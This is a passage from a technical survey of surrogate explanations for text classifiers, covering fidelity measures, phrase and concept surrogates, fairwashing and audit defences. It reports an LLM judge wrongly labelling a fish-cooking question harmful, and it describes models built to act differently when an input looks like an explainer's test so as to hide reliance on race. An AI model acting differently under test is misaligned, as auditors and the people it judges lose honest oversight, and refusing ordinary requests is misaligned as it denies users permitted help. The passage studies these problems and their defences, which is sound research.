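Both gains are probably smaller than they look, because each method's *R*² appears to be measured on the texts used to fit its own surrogate. One rival method that uses a decision tree has a fidelity of exactly 1.000 in every test because, according to the 2023 paper, a deep enough tree can always separate the samples it is given. XPROAX fits at most a few hundred texts and has a coefficient for every word in them, which makes a high *R*² on those texts easy to reach, whereas LIME has one coefficient for each word of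 a short review. A fair comparison would test all the surrogates on the same new texts.

The drop in confidence favours methods that can insert new words, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Putting "terrible" into a positive review will lower most classifiers' confidence. The 2021 paper included a control that deleted up to three random words and inserted a random word with strong opposite sentiment. On restaurant reviews, this control lowered a recurrent network's confidence by 0.14, compared with 0.56 for LIME and 0.83 for XPROAX. So the choice of words matters, but a closer control would delete LIME's top words and insert a strong opposing one.

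The generator also matters a lot. When Cai and colleagues replaced XPROAX's autoencoder with one that had the same structure but was trained differently, the drop in confidence on product reviews fell from 0.57 to 0.33, slightly below LIME's 0.34. For "stay the hell away from this book", the new autoencoder produced unrelated questions as neighbours, such as "where s to the point?". In a stability test on sentences that differed only in their framing ("very bland soup", "the soup is bland"), the adjective's coefficient varied by 0.15 with XPROAX, 0.11 with LIME and 0.08 with XPROB.

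Natural neighbours also make it harder to isolate the effect of each word. LIME deletes words at random, as in a randomized experiment, so differences in output are effects of the deletions. In realistic texts, word choices are correlated. If a generator replaces "bland" with "tasty" whenever it replaces "were" with "was", the regression cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Global surrogates have the same problem. It seems sensible to use generated neighbours to find candidate words, then test those words one at a time in the original text.

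### A surrogate that can bend

Another response to poor local fit is to keep the sampling simple but use a more flexible surrogate. HF-LIME, introduced in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), draws altered inputs directly from a small region around the original, instead of sampling widely and reducing the weight of distant ones. It then fits a model built from *hinge functions*, such as max(0, *x* − *t*), which is zero up to a threshold *t* and rises in a straight line after it. Sums of hinges can follow a curve, and products can represent features that act together.

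Across five datasets, HF-LIME's typical error in reproducing the target model's probabilities was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. Much of this reduction came from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a linear surrogate, had an error 47.0% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME's error was 32.0% lower than LEMON's. The test points also came from the small region on which HF-LIME and LEMON had trained, which put LIME at a disadvantage.

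All five datasets were tables of numbers, such as measurements of wines or patients, and little of the method transfers directly to explanations made by deleting words. A word is either present or absent, and a hinge on a variable with only two values is a straight line, so the bends add nothing. Products would help, because "not" times "bad" is nonzero only when both words are present. But a review with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, so the surrogate has to select among them, and the explanation becomes longer.

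Greater flexibility can also make an explanation worse. The decision tree in Cai and colleagues' tests had perfect fidelity, but it splits on the autoencoder's unnamed numbers, so the method lists frequent words from the generated texts instead. Acting on those lists lowered BERT's confidence on restaurant reviews by 0.23, compared with 0.37 for LIME.

### Why local explanations do not average into a global one

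Averaging each word's LIME coefficients over a thousand reviews may give a poor global surrogate, even if every local explanation is as good as a linear model can be.

Suppose a network outputs 1, for a negative label, when a review contains "bad" without "not", and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the data has equal numbers of long reviews with neither word, only "bad", only "not", and both. In the same limit as before, "bad" has a coefficient of 1 in reviews with only "bad". In reviews with both words, "bad" has a coefficient of 0.5 and "not" has −0.5. In reviews with only "not", its coefficient is 0 because deleting words can't change the output.

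The average coefficients, each taken over the reviews that contain the word, are 0.75 for "bad" and −0.25 for "not", and the average constant is 0.04. The table compares this averaged model with a linear model fitted directly to the network's outputs on all four groups.

| Review contains | Network | Averaged local models | One global fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| "bad" only | 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
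| "not" only | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Both words | 0 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the global fit reproduces every label, while the averaged model mislabels the reviews that contain both words. Counting a coefficient as zero when a review lacks the word changes the averages to 0.375 and −0.125, but the model then mislabels the reviews that contain only "bad".

The average fails because LIME only deletes words. If a review contains "not" but lacks "bad", LIME cannot measure the effect "not" would have if "bad" were there. A global surrogate has to account for differences between reviews, including words that some of them lack, and no local fit used that information. The average also hides differences between the local coefficients. If "predictable" has a coefficient of −0.3 in 80 reviews and 0.4 in the 20 that contain "never predictable", its average of −0.16 is wrong for all 100.

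Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME procedure selects a small set of representative texts whose explanations overlap little, and shows each explanation separately instead of averaging them. A reader can then see that the coefficient of "bad" is 1 in one review and 0.5 in another, and look for the word that accounts for the difference.

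## Replacing single words with phrases, concepts and rules

A surrogate can show only the patterns its features capture, so one that counts single words cannot show that a network classifies "never dull" as positive. The same simple classifiers can instead use features based on phrases, if-then rules, broader concepts, or the explanations a language model generates for its own decisions. The further these features are from raw words, the harder it is for a reader to check them against the text.

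### Pairs and triples of words

The smallest change is to add each pair or triple of neighbouring words as a feature. The study of ChatGPT's refusals did this, so "what are" could appear among its predictors. Suppose a logistic regression gives "never" a weight of −0.3, "dull" −1.2 and "never dull" 2.0. A review containing "never dull" gets all three weights, which together raise its score by 0.5, while "dull" alone still lowers it.

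Individual weights become harder to interpret, because −1.2 is no longer the effect of "dull" in every review. Phrases also miss links between words that are further apart. For example, no pair or triple of adjacent words in "never for a moment dull" contains both "never" and "dull".

The number of features grows quickly too. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million ordered pairs and 8 trillion triples, though few of them occur in practice. A collection of 2,000 reviews with 300 words each has only 598,000 places where a pair can occur, so most of its distinct pairs appear only once or twice, which is too rarely to estimate their weights reliably.

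Some networks already detect phrases, which a surrogate can use as features. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, studied a convolutional network with 150 filters, each of which detects a kind of phrase two to four words long. The network's last layers compute the label from the strength of each filter's best match. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni fitted decision trees to predict the network's labels from the same 150 match strengths.

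On scientific abstracts, trees with 325 to 565 nodes reached a fidelity of 0.89 (macro-F1). On product reviews, the trees needed more than 5,500 nodes to reach 0.85. The trees had all the information that the network's last layers had, so missing features cannot explain why they disagreed with the network. Reviews often mention good and bad points together, and a tree needs many branches to imitate a network that combines them all at once.

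In one test, people saw three fragments of a text and guessed the label the network had given it. Scores ran from −1 (confident and wrong) to 1 (confident and right). For the abstracts, randomly chosen phrases scored 0.29 and randomly chosen words 0.07, so a phrase is more informative than a word simply because it is longer. But the single words chosen by LIME scored 0.70, ahead of the trees' phrases at 0.51, so choosing the right fragments mattered more than their length.

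### Word-sequence rules and a language model's next word

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how far phrase counts can go in describing a language model. The model had 160 million parameters and had learned from simple children's stories. Each of Nguyen's rules takes up to seven of the latest tokens and keeps, drops or replaces each one with a wildcard that matches anything. It then looks up what followed the resulting pattern α in the training data:

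$$R_\alpha(t) = \frac{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ was followed by } t}{\text{number of times } \alpha \text{ was followed by any token}}$$

For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether both had the same most likely next token. In one story, the next word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb". The closest rule matched a full stop, any one token, and then "loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play" instead.

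The table compares this procedure with a single fixed rule, which always uses the longest run of recent tokens that also occurs in the training data.

| Longest context (tokens) | Rules to choose from | Agreement of best rule | Agreement of fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 89 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 378 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

A slightly different measure of closeness raised the 78.0% to 79%. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

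Only the last column measures fidelity as a surrogate, because elsewhere the best rule is chosen after seeing the model's answer. With 378 rules to choose from, one will often match by luck. Going from five tokens to seven added 9.2 points with hindsight but only 2.1 points without it. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because the method doesn't predict which rule will apply.

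Agreement between training runs is a partial clue to where a rule will fit. Nguyen trained the model five times with the data in different orders, and some rule usually came close when the five versions agreed. During training, the model first moved closer to rules of four tokens or fewer, then away from them. A surrogate limited to short phrases may therefore fit a half-trained model better than a finished one.

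### If-then rules for a whole classifier

A rule can combine words that are far apart, and it can require a word to be absent. Sushil and colleagues built the newsgroup rules mentioned earlier, with their macro-F1 of 0.80, in three steps:

1. For each word in a document, compute the gradient of the network's score for its predicted label, which shows whether more of that word would raise or lower the score. Record 1 if it would raise the score, −1 if it would lower it, and 0 if the word is absent.
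2. Keep the 1,000 most informative words.
3. Learn rules for one topic at a time. The algorithm adds conditions to a rule until it picks out the topic well, removes conditions that do not help on other documents, sets aside the documents that the rule covers, and starts on the next rule.

Some rules are easy to read, such as "circuit = 1", which means electronics and was right for all 32 documents it covered. Others work by elimination. One electronics rule requires "used" to be present and eight other words to be absent, including "medication" and "key", which would suggest cryptography. A list of word weights would not show this combination as a single reason.

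But the rules depend on the network more than they appear to. "Circuit = 1" means that the word is present and that it raises the score of the label the network chose. A reader therefore has to run the network before applying the rule to a new document, and the feature already contains information about the answer. A related experiment with true labels shows the effect. The "circuit" rule was right for 53 of 55 documents when the feature recorded only whether the word was present, and for 53 of 53 when it used signs computed from each document's true label. The two exceptions presumably dropped out because "circuit" did not raise the score for their correct label.

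The 0.80 figure also seems to come from the documents used to fit the rules. The counts beside the electronics rules add up to 1,579 documents, almost exactly the size of the test set, and give the reported precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.64. Sushil and colleagues also chose the best rule set from many runs, whose scores had standard deviations of 10% to 18%, depending on the topic. Fidelity on new documents could be noticeably lower.

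Rule sets with nearly the same score often contained different rules. For cryptography, these sets gave 97% of documents the same label as the chosen set but shared only 50% of its rules on average. Quoting any one of those rules as the reason for the network's prediction would therefore be unwise.

### GloVE and the rules of a language model judge

Companies use language models as judges, for example to decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to summarise such a judge's decisions as rules about concepts.

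The first part of the method, CLoVE, explains single decisions made by a language model acting as a judge. A second language model proposes reasons for each possible label, and LIME finds the words that influenced the judge. Another language model then discards any reason that those words do not support. For example, one judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. CLoVE's explanation is that it did so because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

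The second part, GloVE, merges many such explanations. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose names for each group, and keeps the name implied by the most concepts in the group. After several rounds, it turns the remaining concepts into rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". The "despite" part is also a condition, so the rule applies only if at least one of B and C is present.

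The table shows how often the rules agreed with two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The comparison method, GELPE, finds the words important to individual decisions and fits a decision tree to them.

| Test collection | Granite, GloVE | Granite, word tree | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, word tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
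| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, the average is 0.85 with concepts and 0.52 with words. For LlamaGuard, words do slightly better, at 0.80 against 0.78 for concepts. But the word tree's F1 score for LlamaGuard on XSTest is only 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, so the tree probably labelled nearly everything there harmless.

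The highest agreement figures are the least informative because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a surrogate that labels everything harmful would agree with a competent judge almost every time. When Gajcin and colleagues removed the step that checks the names of merged concepts, agreement with Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 0.99 to 0.0. This would happen if the judge labelled every request harmful and the reduced surrogate labelled every one harmless.

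In a user study, 18 people predicted a judge's decisions on ten XSTest prompts after seeing one of the two explanations. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who saw the word-based ones 58%, not a significant difference. With about 90 answers per group, the study could have detected only a large effect. Even participants who followed the rules perfectly would have had limited accuracy, because the rules matched the two judges on only 74% and 60% of XSTest prompts. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the explanations.

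### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

Concepts can also come from the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. One number in such a list usually reflects many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the list *e* as a longer list *z* in which only a few entries are above zero, and then reconstructs *e* from *z*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

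TopK sets all but the *k* largest entries to zero, and ReLU does the same to any remaining negative entries. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to make the reconstruction *ê* as close to *e* as possible. Because only a few entries can be nonzero for each text, an entry often represents one recognisable idea.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a readable classifier on this basis, HypotheSAEs, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained an autoencoder with roughly a thousand entries on a collection of texts, then used a regression with a penalty on absolute weights to select the entries, typically 20, that best predicted an outcome. GPT-4o named each entry by comparing texts that activated it strongly with texts that activated it weakly. A cheaper model then marked which new texts contained each named concept, and a second regression predicted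 the outcome from those marks. For restaurant reviews, "mentions plans to return to the restaurant" predicted a high rating and "mentions issues related to food safety" a low one. The 20 concepts together explained 76% of the variation in ratings.

A classifier that used counts of 300 partisan phrases from earlier research to separate Republican from Democratic speeches in the US Congress had an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 concepts raised this to 0.74. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random Republican speech as more Republican than a random Democratic one. The concepts were also clearer than the phrases. For example, "oil companies" was a Democratic phrase, but the corresponding concept was criticism of oil companies.

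Putting an entry into words can lose some of its predictive value, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For an entry *Z* and its named concept *Ẑ*,

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\big)}$$

Precision is the share of texts with the concept that activate the entry, and recall is the share of texts activating the entry that contain the concept. If both are 0.8, and the entry and the concept each occur in 10% of reviews, the limit is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Suppose a network labels 90% of reviews positive when the entry is active and 40% otherwise. The entry's difference is 0.5, so the concept's must be at least 0.28. If the entry's difference were only 0.2, the concept's could be zero.

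These regressions predicted real ratings and parties, so they are true-label classifiers. A surrogate would instead be fitted to a target model's predictions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for other variables. If the true label were one of those variables, the method could find concepts associated with the network's decisions among reviews that people gave the same label.

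In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an autoencoder with 6,144 entries on the internal activations of a BERT model that sorts news into four topics. For each entry, they counted the predicted and true labels of the articles that activated it. Users of their tool can then look for entries common in sports predictions, or in technology articles that the model mistook for business. This treats each entry separately, much as naive Bayes treats words. Fitting a regression from the entries to the model's log-odds would produce a surrogate. Some of the five doctoral students who tried the tool doubted the quality of the entries, partly because they could not interpret some of them or reproduce their behaviour with test sentences.

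*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a linear layer on fixed, readable autoencoder entries to score a language model's responses. The result replaces a conventional reward model rather than serving as a surrogate for one, although the network that computes the entries remains opaque.

Autoencoders have also done badly in some tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, review a study of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using autoencoder entries did no better than ones using the language model's original numbers. They reply that the study tested the detection of concepts chosen in advance, whereas autoencoders' strength is finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. That is a fair defence of using them to explain a model, but a surrogate built on them will probably lose some fidelity compared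 with one built on the original numbers.

### Reasons that the model states itself

A language model can name its own concepts. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, ask a model for a label, its probability, a short list of factors behind the decision and a weight for each factor. They then change the weights slightly at random, send them back with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. After many repetitions, they fit a local linear model:

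$$p = \beta_1w_1 + \beta_2w_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here *w* denotes the altered weights and *p* is the model's output probability. For a film review, β might show that the probability of "positive" rises with the weight on the acting and falls with the weight on the pacing.

Unlike LIME, the method comes with a rule for the size of the changes. Large changes bring in curvature that a straight line cannot follow, and small ones are hard to distinguish from noise. Balancing the two errors gives an optimal size of

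$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9\,d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)}$$

for *d* factors, *n* repetitions, noise variance σ² and curvature *H*, which has to be estimated from the same answers.

The linear fit was modest, with average *R*² ranging from 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews to 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on hate speech. With five factors and 50 repetitions, random answers would give about 0.10. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values partly to confident decisions, for which the probability hardly changes.

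The surrogates were also tested on changed texts. A language model rewrote each text to shift the factors, for instance by turning "thoroughly uninteresting" into "somewhat engaging". The target model then produced a new probability and new weights, and the surrogate predicted the probability from those weights. The surrogate did better than always guessing 0.5 or the average, and better than SHAP, another attribution method, in all but two settings.

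In a separate comparison, people judged whether each coefficient had the direction they expected. Agreement was 0.60 to 0.84 on the three general datasets and 0.46 to 0.70 on medical cases, where the three physicians agreed with one another at a rate of 0.64.

These results show that the models' answers are fairly consistent with one another, but not that the stated factors produced the original label. A model that receives a higher weight for "acting" may raise its probability because it treats the number as an instruction. Even in the rewriting test, the model itself reports both the weights and the probability. Chen and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about the model's internal reasoning.

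### A second opaque model

Using GPT-4o to name the concepts that explain another model leaves two models to explain. HypotheSAEs uses one model to turn texts into numbers, a second to name the concepts and a third to detect them. GloVE's rules also depend on several language models, and Gajcin and colleagues accept that the rules may inherit those models' biases. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adds that when a language model writes and scores the explanations, the quality of the explanations is hard to separate from the interpretability of the underlying features.

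The objection is most serious when a concept is close to the label. On restaurant reviews, a rival method explained slightly more of the variation than HypotheSAEs (78% against 76%), using concepts such as disappointment with the overall dining experience. Movva and colleagues point out that such a concept nearly restates the task. A language model that can detect this disappointment has already classified the review, so a surrogate built on its outputs could have very high fidelity and explain almost nothing.

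One reply is that the language model can have an easier task than the network being explained. A person can check whether a review mentions plans to return, but not what made the network label the review negative. An auditor could mark 200 reviews by hand and measure how often the language model agrees. This check works well for specific concepts but poorly for vague ones such as "distressing imagery", which people also disagree about.

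Another reply is to keep language models out of the measurement. One can compute fidelity from the autoencoder's numbers and use the names only as captions, as long as the report also states how much fidelity is lost when the named concepts replace the numbers. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* goes further by assessing features without generating descriptions. GloVE's safeguard is weaker because its checks also rely on language models. Removing the check on merged names usually lowered fidelity, but in a few cases it raised the share of matching decisions.

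LAMP names the factors without a second model, but it relies on the first model's description of itself being accurate. The prototype sentences described earlier show real text instead of generated names, though the similarities still come from a separate language model.

Researchers can check how much the concept-detecting model contributes by having it label the reviews directly and measuring how often its labels match the target model's. If they match on 92% of reviews and the concept surrogate's match on 90%, the surrogate's fidelity may come mostly from the concept-detecting model's own judgement of the reviews. Repeating the detection with an unrelated language model would then show whether the concept weights stay the same.

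## When a surrogate agrees with the network for different reasons

Suppose a network that correctly handles negation labels 1,000 short reviews. Half the reviews contain "good" and the other half contain "bad", and in 10% of each half "not" comes directly before that word. The table shows the network's labels next to those of a logistic regression on single words, fitted to the network's labels.

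| Review contains | Number of reviews | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 450 | positive | positive |
| "not good" | 50 | negative | positive |
| "bad" | 450 | negative | negative |
| "not bad" | 50 | positive | negative |

The surrogate gives "good" a weight of about 2.2, "bad" about −2.2 and "not" zero. "Not" occurs in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and equally often with "good" and "bad", so no single weight for it would improve the fit. The surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of the reviews (a kappa of 0.8), but it is wrong about every review that contains "not".

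Anyone reading these weights would conclude that the network ignores "not", although the word reverses the network's label every time. The 90% fidelity doesn't reveal this error, because a network that did ignore "not" but mislabelled a random tenth of the reviews would lead to nearly the same weights and the same fidelity. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would not help. If only 2% of the reviews contained "not", fidelity would rise to 98%, but the surrogate would still disagree with the network on every review containing the word.

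The word "not" appears in all 100 disagreements and none of the 900 agreements, which points to the missing rule. One can find such words by fitting a second simple classifier to predict where the surrogate and the network disagree, then reading its weights. Real disagreements have many causes, so the result would be less clear, but a word that is much more common in them than elsewhere is a good candidate for a rule the surrogate has missed.

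### Agreement on answers and agreement on evidence

The surrogate above fails because its features can't express the rule. Models with no such limit can also give the same answers while depending on different parts of the text. Chlenski and colleagues tested this with the eleven language models and the yes-or-no questions described earlier, which come from a dataset called BoolQ. They deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in each model's log-odds:

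$$\Delta\ell = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without the sentence})$$

They then compared these changes between pairs of models. The median *r*² was 0.451, compared with 0.718 for the log-odds themselves. It fell to 0.168 when they deleted single words instead of sentences.

Much of the gap at sentence level comes from pooling questions whose true answer is yes with those whose true answer is no, which raises agreement on log-odds. The gap by itself therefore doesn't show that the models agree on the answer but disagree about the evidence. Suppose two models' log-odds average 3 when the true answer is yes and −3 when it is no, with random variation of variance 1 that is unrelated between the models. Then *r*² is (9/10)² = 0.81 over all the questions and zero within each class. Deleting a sentence doesn't change which answer is true, so this shared difference between the classes cancels out of Δℓ.

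Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o show the effect clearly. Their prediction agreement was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 and 0.35 within the two true classes. For the median pair, agreement on deletions was about 0.43 in each class, close to the within-class agreement on predictions. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, with agreement above 0.5 on deletions and about 0.2 on predictions. This reversal is again partly due to the narrower range of the log-odds.

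So the figure of 0.718 mostly overstated how alike the models were. The single-word result of 0.168 is more worrying because it is far below even the within-class agreement on predictions. Deleting one word usually changes the log-odds very little, so noise may explain part of this gap.

Agreement on evidence also varied between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts where Qwen's own answer depended most strongly on one sentence, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for choosing at random and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not distinguish the two groups of prompts.

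These surrogates are language models that nobody fitted to their targets, so the numbers are not estimates for a word-count surrogate, which could do better or worse. But for word-count surrogates too, agreement on outputs has to be measured separately from agreement on the effect of deletions. Unlike a language model, a linear surrogate that uses plain word counts predicts the same effect for deleting one "good" from a review whatever the other words are, so it cannot match a network whose response depends on context.

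### Equal accuracy, different words

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, compared a linear SVM on TF-IDF values with a convolutional network that reads two neighbouring words at a time. Both sorted newsgroup messages into 20 topics with almost the same accuracy, 80.10% for the SVM and 80.19% for the network. To see which words each model relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's score among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. For a linear SVM, this gives each word its contribution as defined earlier, plus a share of the constant.

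The network and the SVM relied on very different words. The network's top words for each topic were nearly all related to that topic. The SVM's top words for space included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". "Henry" occurs 201 times in the training messages, and 79.1% of those uses are in messages about space. In one message, the SVM treated "the", "is" and "of" as highly relevant to whether the message was about medicine, and "sickness" and "distress" as evidence against it. The word "weightlessness" does not appear in the training messages, so the SVM had to ignore it, but the network could use it because its word vectors came from a much larger body of text.

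Part of the contrast comes from how the lists were made. "She" reached the SVM's top 20 for medicine because one message uses it 18 times and the SVM scores all of a word's uses in a message together. The network scores each use separately, so repetition cannot raise a word's rank in the same way.

The SVM was trained on the true labels, so it was not a surrogate for the network. An SVM trained on the network's predicted labels would probably still have relied on "henry". If the network recognises space messages by their subject matter, it will still label most messages containing "henry" as space, so the name will help any model trained to reproduce those labels.

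Even two copies of the same network can depend on different words. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of a language model such as BERT. The two classifiers gave the same label to the vast majority of texts. For texts on which the two agreed, Zafar and colleagues listed the top quarter of words by importance in each network. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of words in both lists by the number in at least one.

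For BERT on sentences from film reviews, this ratio was 0.53 when importance was measured with integrated gradients and 0.63 with SHAP. A ratio of 0.53 means each list shares about 69% of its words with the other. Attribution methods have errors, so part of the difference may come from the measurement rather than the networks.

If the difference is even partly real, it limits what we can learn from any surrogate fitted to hard labels. When two networks assign the same labels to every text in a collection, the same procedure fits the same surrogate to both. If the networks then react differently when a word is deleted, the surrogate must be wrong about at least one of them, even though its fidelity is the same for both. Fitting the surrogate to log-odds helps because networks differ in their log-odds more often than in their labels.

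### Surrogates chosen because they look fair

Because different surrogates can imitate the same model, a dishonest company can also choose which explanation to show. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied a company that must explain the decisions of an unfair model. The company searches many faithful surrogates and shows one that seems fair, rather than the most faithful one. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction.

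On census data about income, the model's gap between men and women was 0.13. From a large set of short rule lists that imitated the model, the researchers kept those with at most half its gap and chose the most faithful. That list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 0.058. On data about reoffending, the model's gap between racial groups was 0.17, while the chosen list had a gap of 0.080 and agreed with the model on 74.8% of people. Explanations of single decisions were even easier to make look fair. For every woman whom the income model had rejected, the researchers found a rule list that gave her the same decision and showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her.

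Most people in the census data have low incomes, so a surrogate that predicted a low income for everyone would also have fairly high fidelity, and its gap would be zero.

A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested logistic regression and other simple models on four datasets. It found logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the model they imitated, with fidelities above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on the four datasets. These surrogates had roughly the same fidelity and unfairness on people whose data had not been used to fit them. They often transferred to other models too. For example, one that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. An auditor who tests the surrogate on new cases, which is normally good practice, would therefore seldom notice anything wrong.

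These are tables of personal data, but text probably leaves even more room for such choices. When "special" and "effects" always occur together, a surrogate can drop either word without losing fidelity. Similarly, if a comment filter penalises the name of a group, a surrogate could omit the name and put the weight on words that usually accompany it.

As a check, Aïvodji and colleagues propose computing the range of unfairness among surrogates with high fidelity. If the range is narrow and close to the model's own value, there is little to gain by choosing among them. If it is wide, what the explanation shows depends largely on which surrogate is chosen. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, where manipulation was also harder.

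The same idea works for a single word, here the group's name, by refitting the surrogate with that word's weight fixed at zero and measuring how much fidelity falls. If it falls from 91.0% to 90.9%, the surrogate gives almost no evidence about whether the network uses the name.

Often, though, an auditor can measure unfairness without a surrogate. With query access, they can run the model on real cases from both groups and compare its decisions.

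### Models that behave differently under test

A dishonest developer can also tamper with the model instead of the explanation, by exploiting the difference between LIME's altered inputs and real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presented a model that discriminated on real cases but based its answers on something harmless when an input looked artificial.

In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the original model used only race. After the change, race was no longer the most important feature in LIME's explanation of any test case, and the model's decisions on real cases were the same as before. In one example, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0. Hiding race from SHAP was somewhat harder. In the version built to do this, race no longer ranked first in 84% of cases, and the model's decisions matched the original's on only 91% of real cases.

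LIME's linear model may fit very well in such a case, because it accurately describes how the model being explained responds to artificial inputs. The error is assuming that the model responds to real inputs the same way. These experiments also used tabular data, but the weakness presumably extends to text, because fragments such as "I this movie" are easy to distinguish from real reviews.

Most proposed defences try to make the test resemble normal use. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) replaces the artificial inputs of LIME and SHAP with more realistic ones from a data generator, which makes the test harder for a model to detect. The title refers to cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. For text, realistic samples bring back the problem seen with XPROAX, where words change together and their separate effects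 become hard to estimate.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, still use artificial inputs but check the model's answers to them. They compare each answer with the model's answers to the nearest real cases, and treat too many unusual answers as a sign of deception. They then discard the suspicious inputs to get a corrected explanation. When they did this on the COMPAS data, race reappeared among LIME's top features.

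The method caught every attack without a false alarm, but for LIME this needed a threshold between 0.11, the highest score of an honest model, and 0.12, the lowest score of a deceptive one. An auditor who had to fix the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong. For SHAP, any threshold from 0 to 0.12 worked.

A company might also alter the answers it gives an auditor. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests for inconsistencies in those answers. On census income data, the test detected randomly altered decisions with 80% probability and shifted scores with 57% probability. It can't catch a company that answers honestly but picks a flattering surrogate.

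A simpler option for text auditors is to make small edits that keep the text natural. A review still looks ordinary after "newsletter" is removed from its footer or "she" is changed to "he" throughout. Such queries would be hard for a model to detect, especially when mixed with ordinary ones.

### Comparing the predicted change with the real one

Small edits are also the most direct test of whether a surrogate is faithful to the target model. A surrogate's weight for a word implies a prediction about how the output will change if the word is deleted. One can delete the word, query the target model again, and compare the actual change with the predicted one.

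In the negation example, suppose the network's log-odds are 4 for positive reviews, −4 for negative ones, and 0 for a text with neither "good" nor "bad". A linear surrogate fitted to these log-odds by least squares gives "good" a weight of 3.2, "bad" −3.2 and "not" 0.

| Deleted word | Review | Change in surrogate | Change in network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | −3.2 | −4 |
| "good" | "not good" | −3.2 | +4 |
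| "not" | "not good" | 0 | +8 |
| "bad" | "bad" | +3.2 | +4 |
| "bad" | "not bad" | +3.2 | −4 |
| "not" | "not bad" | 0 | −8 |

The surrogate's *R*² for the log-odds is 0.64 over all 1,000 reviews and 0.46 for the 1,100 possible deletions. Plain "good" and "bad" dominate both figures, so neither shows where the problem is. Reporting the deletions of "not" separately makes it clear, because the surrogate predicts no change while the network's label flips every time.

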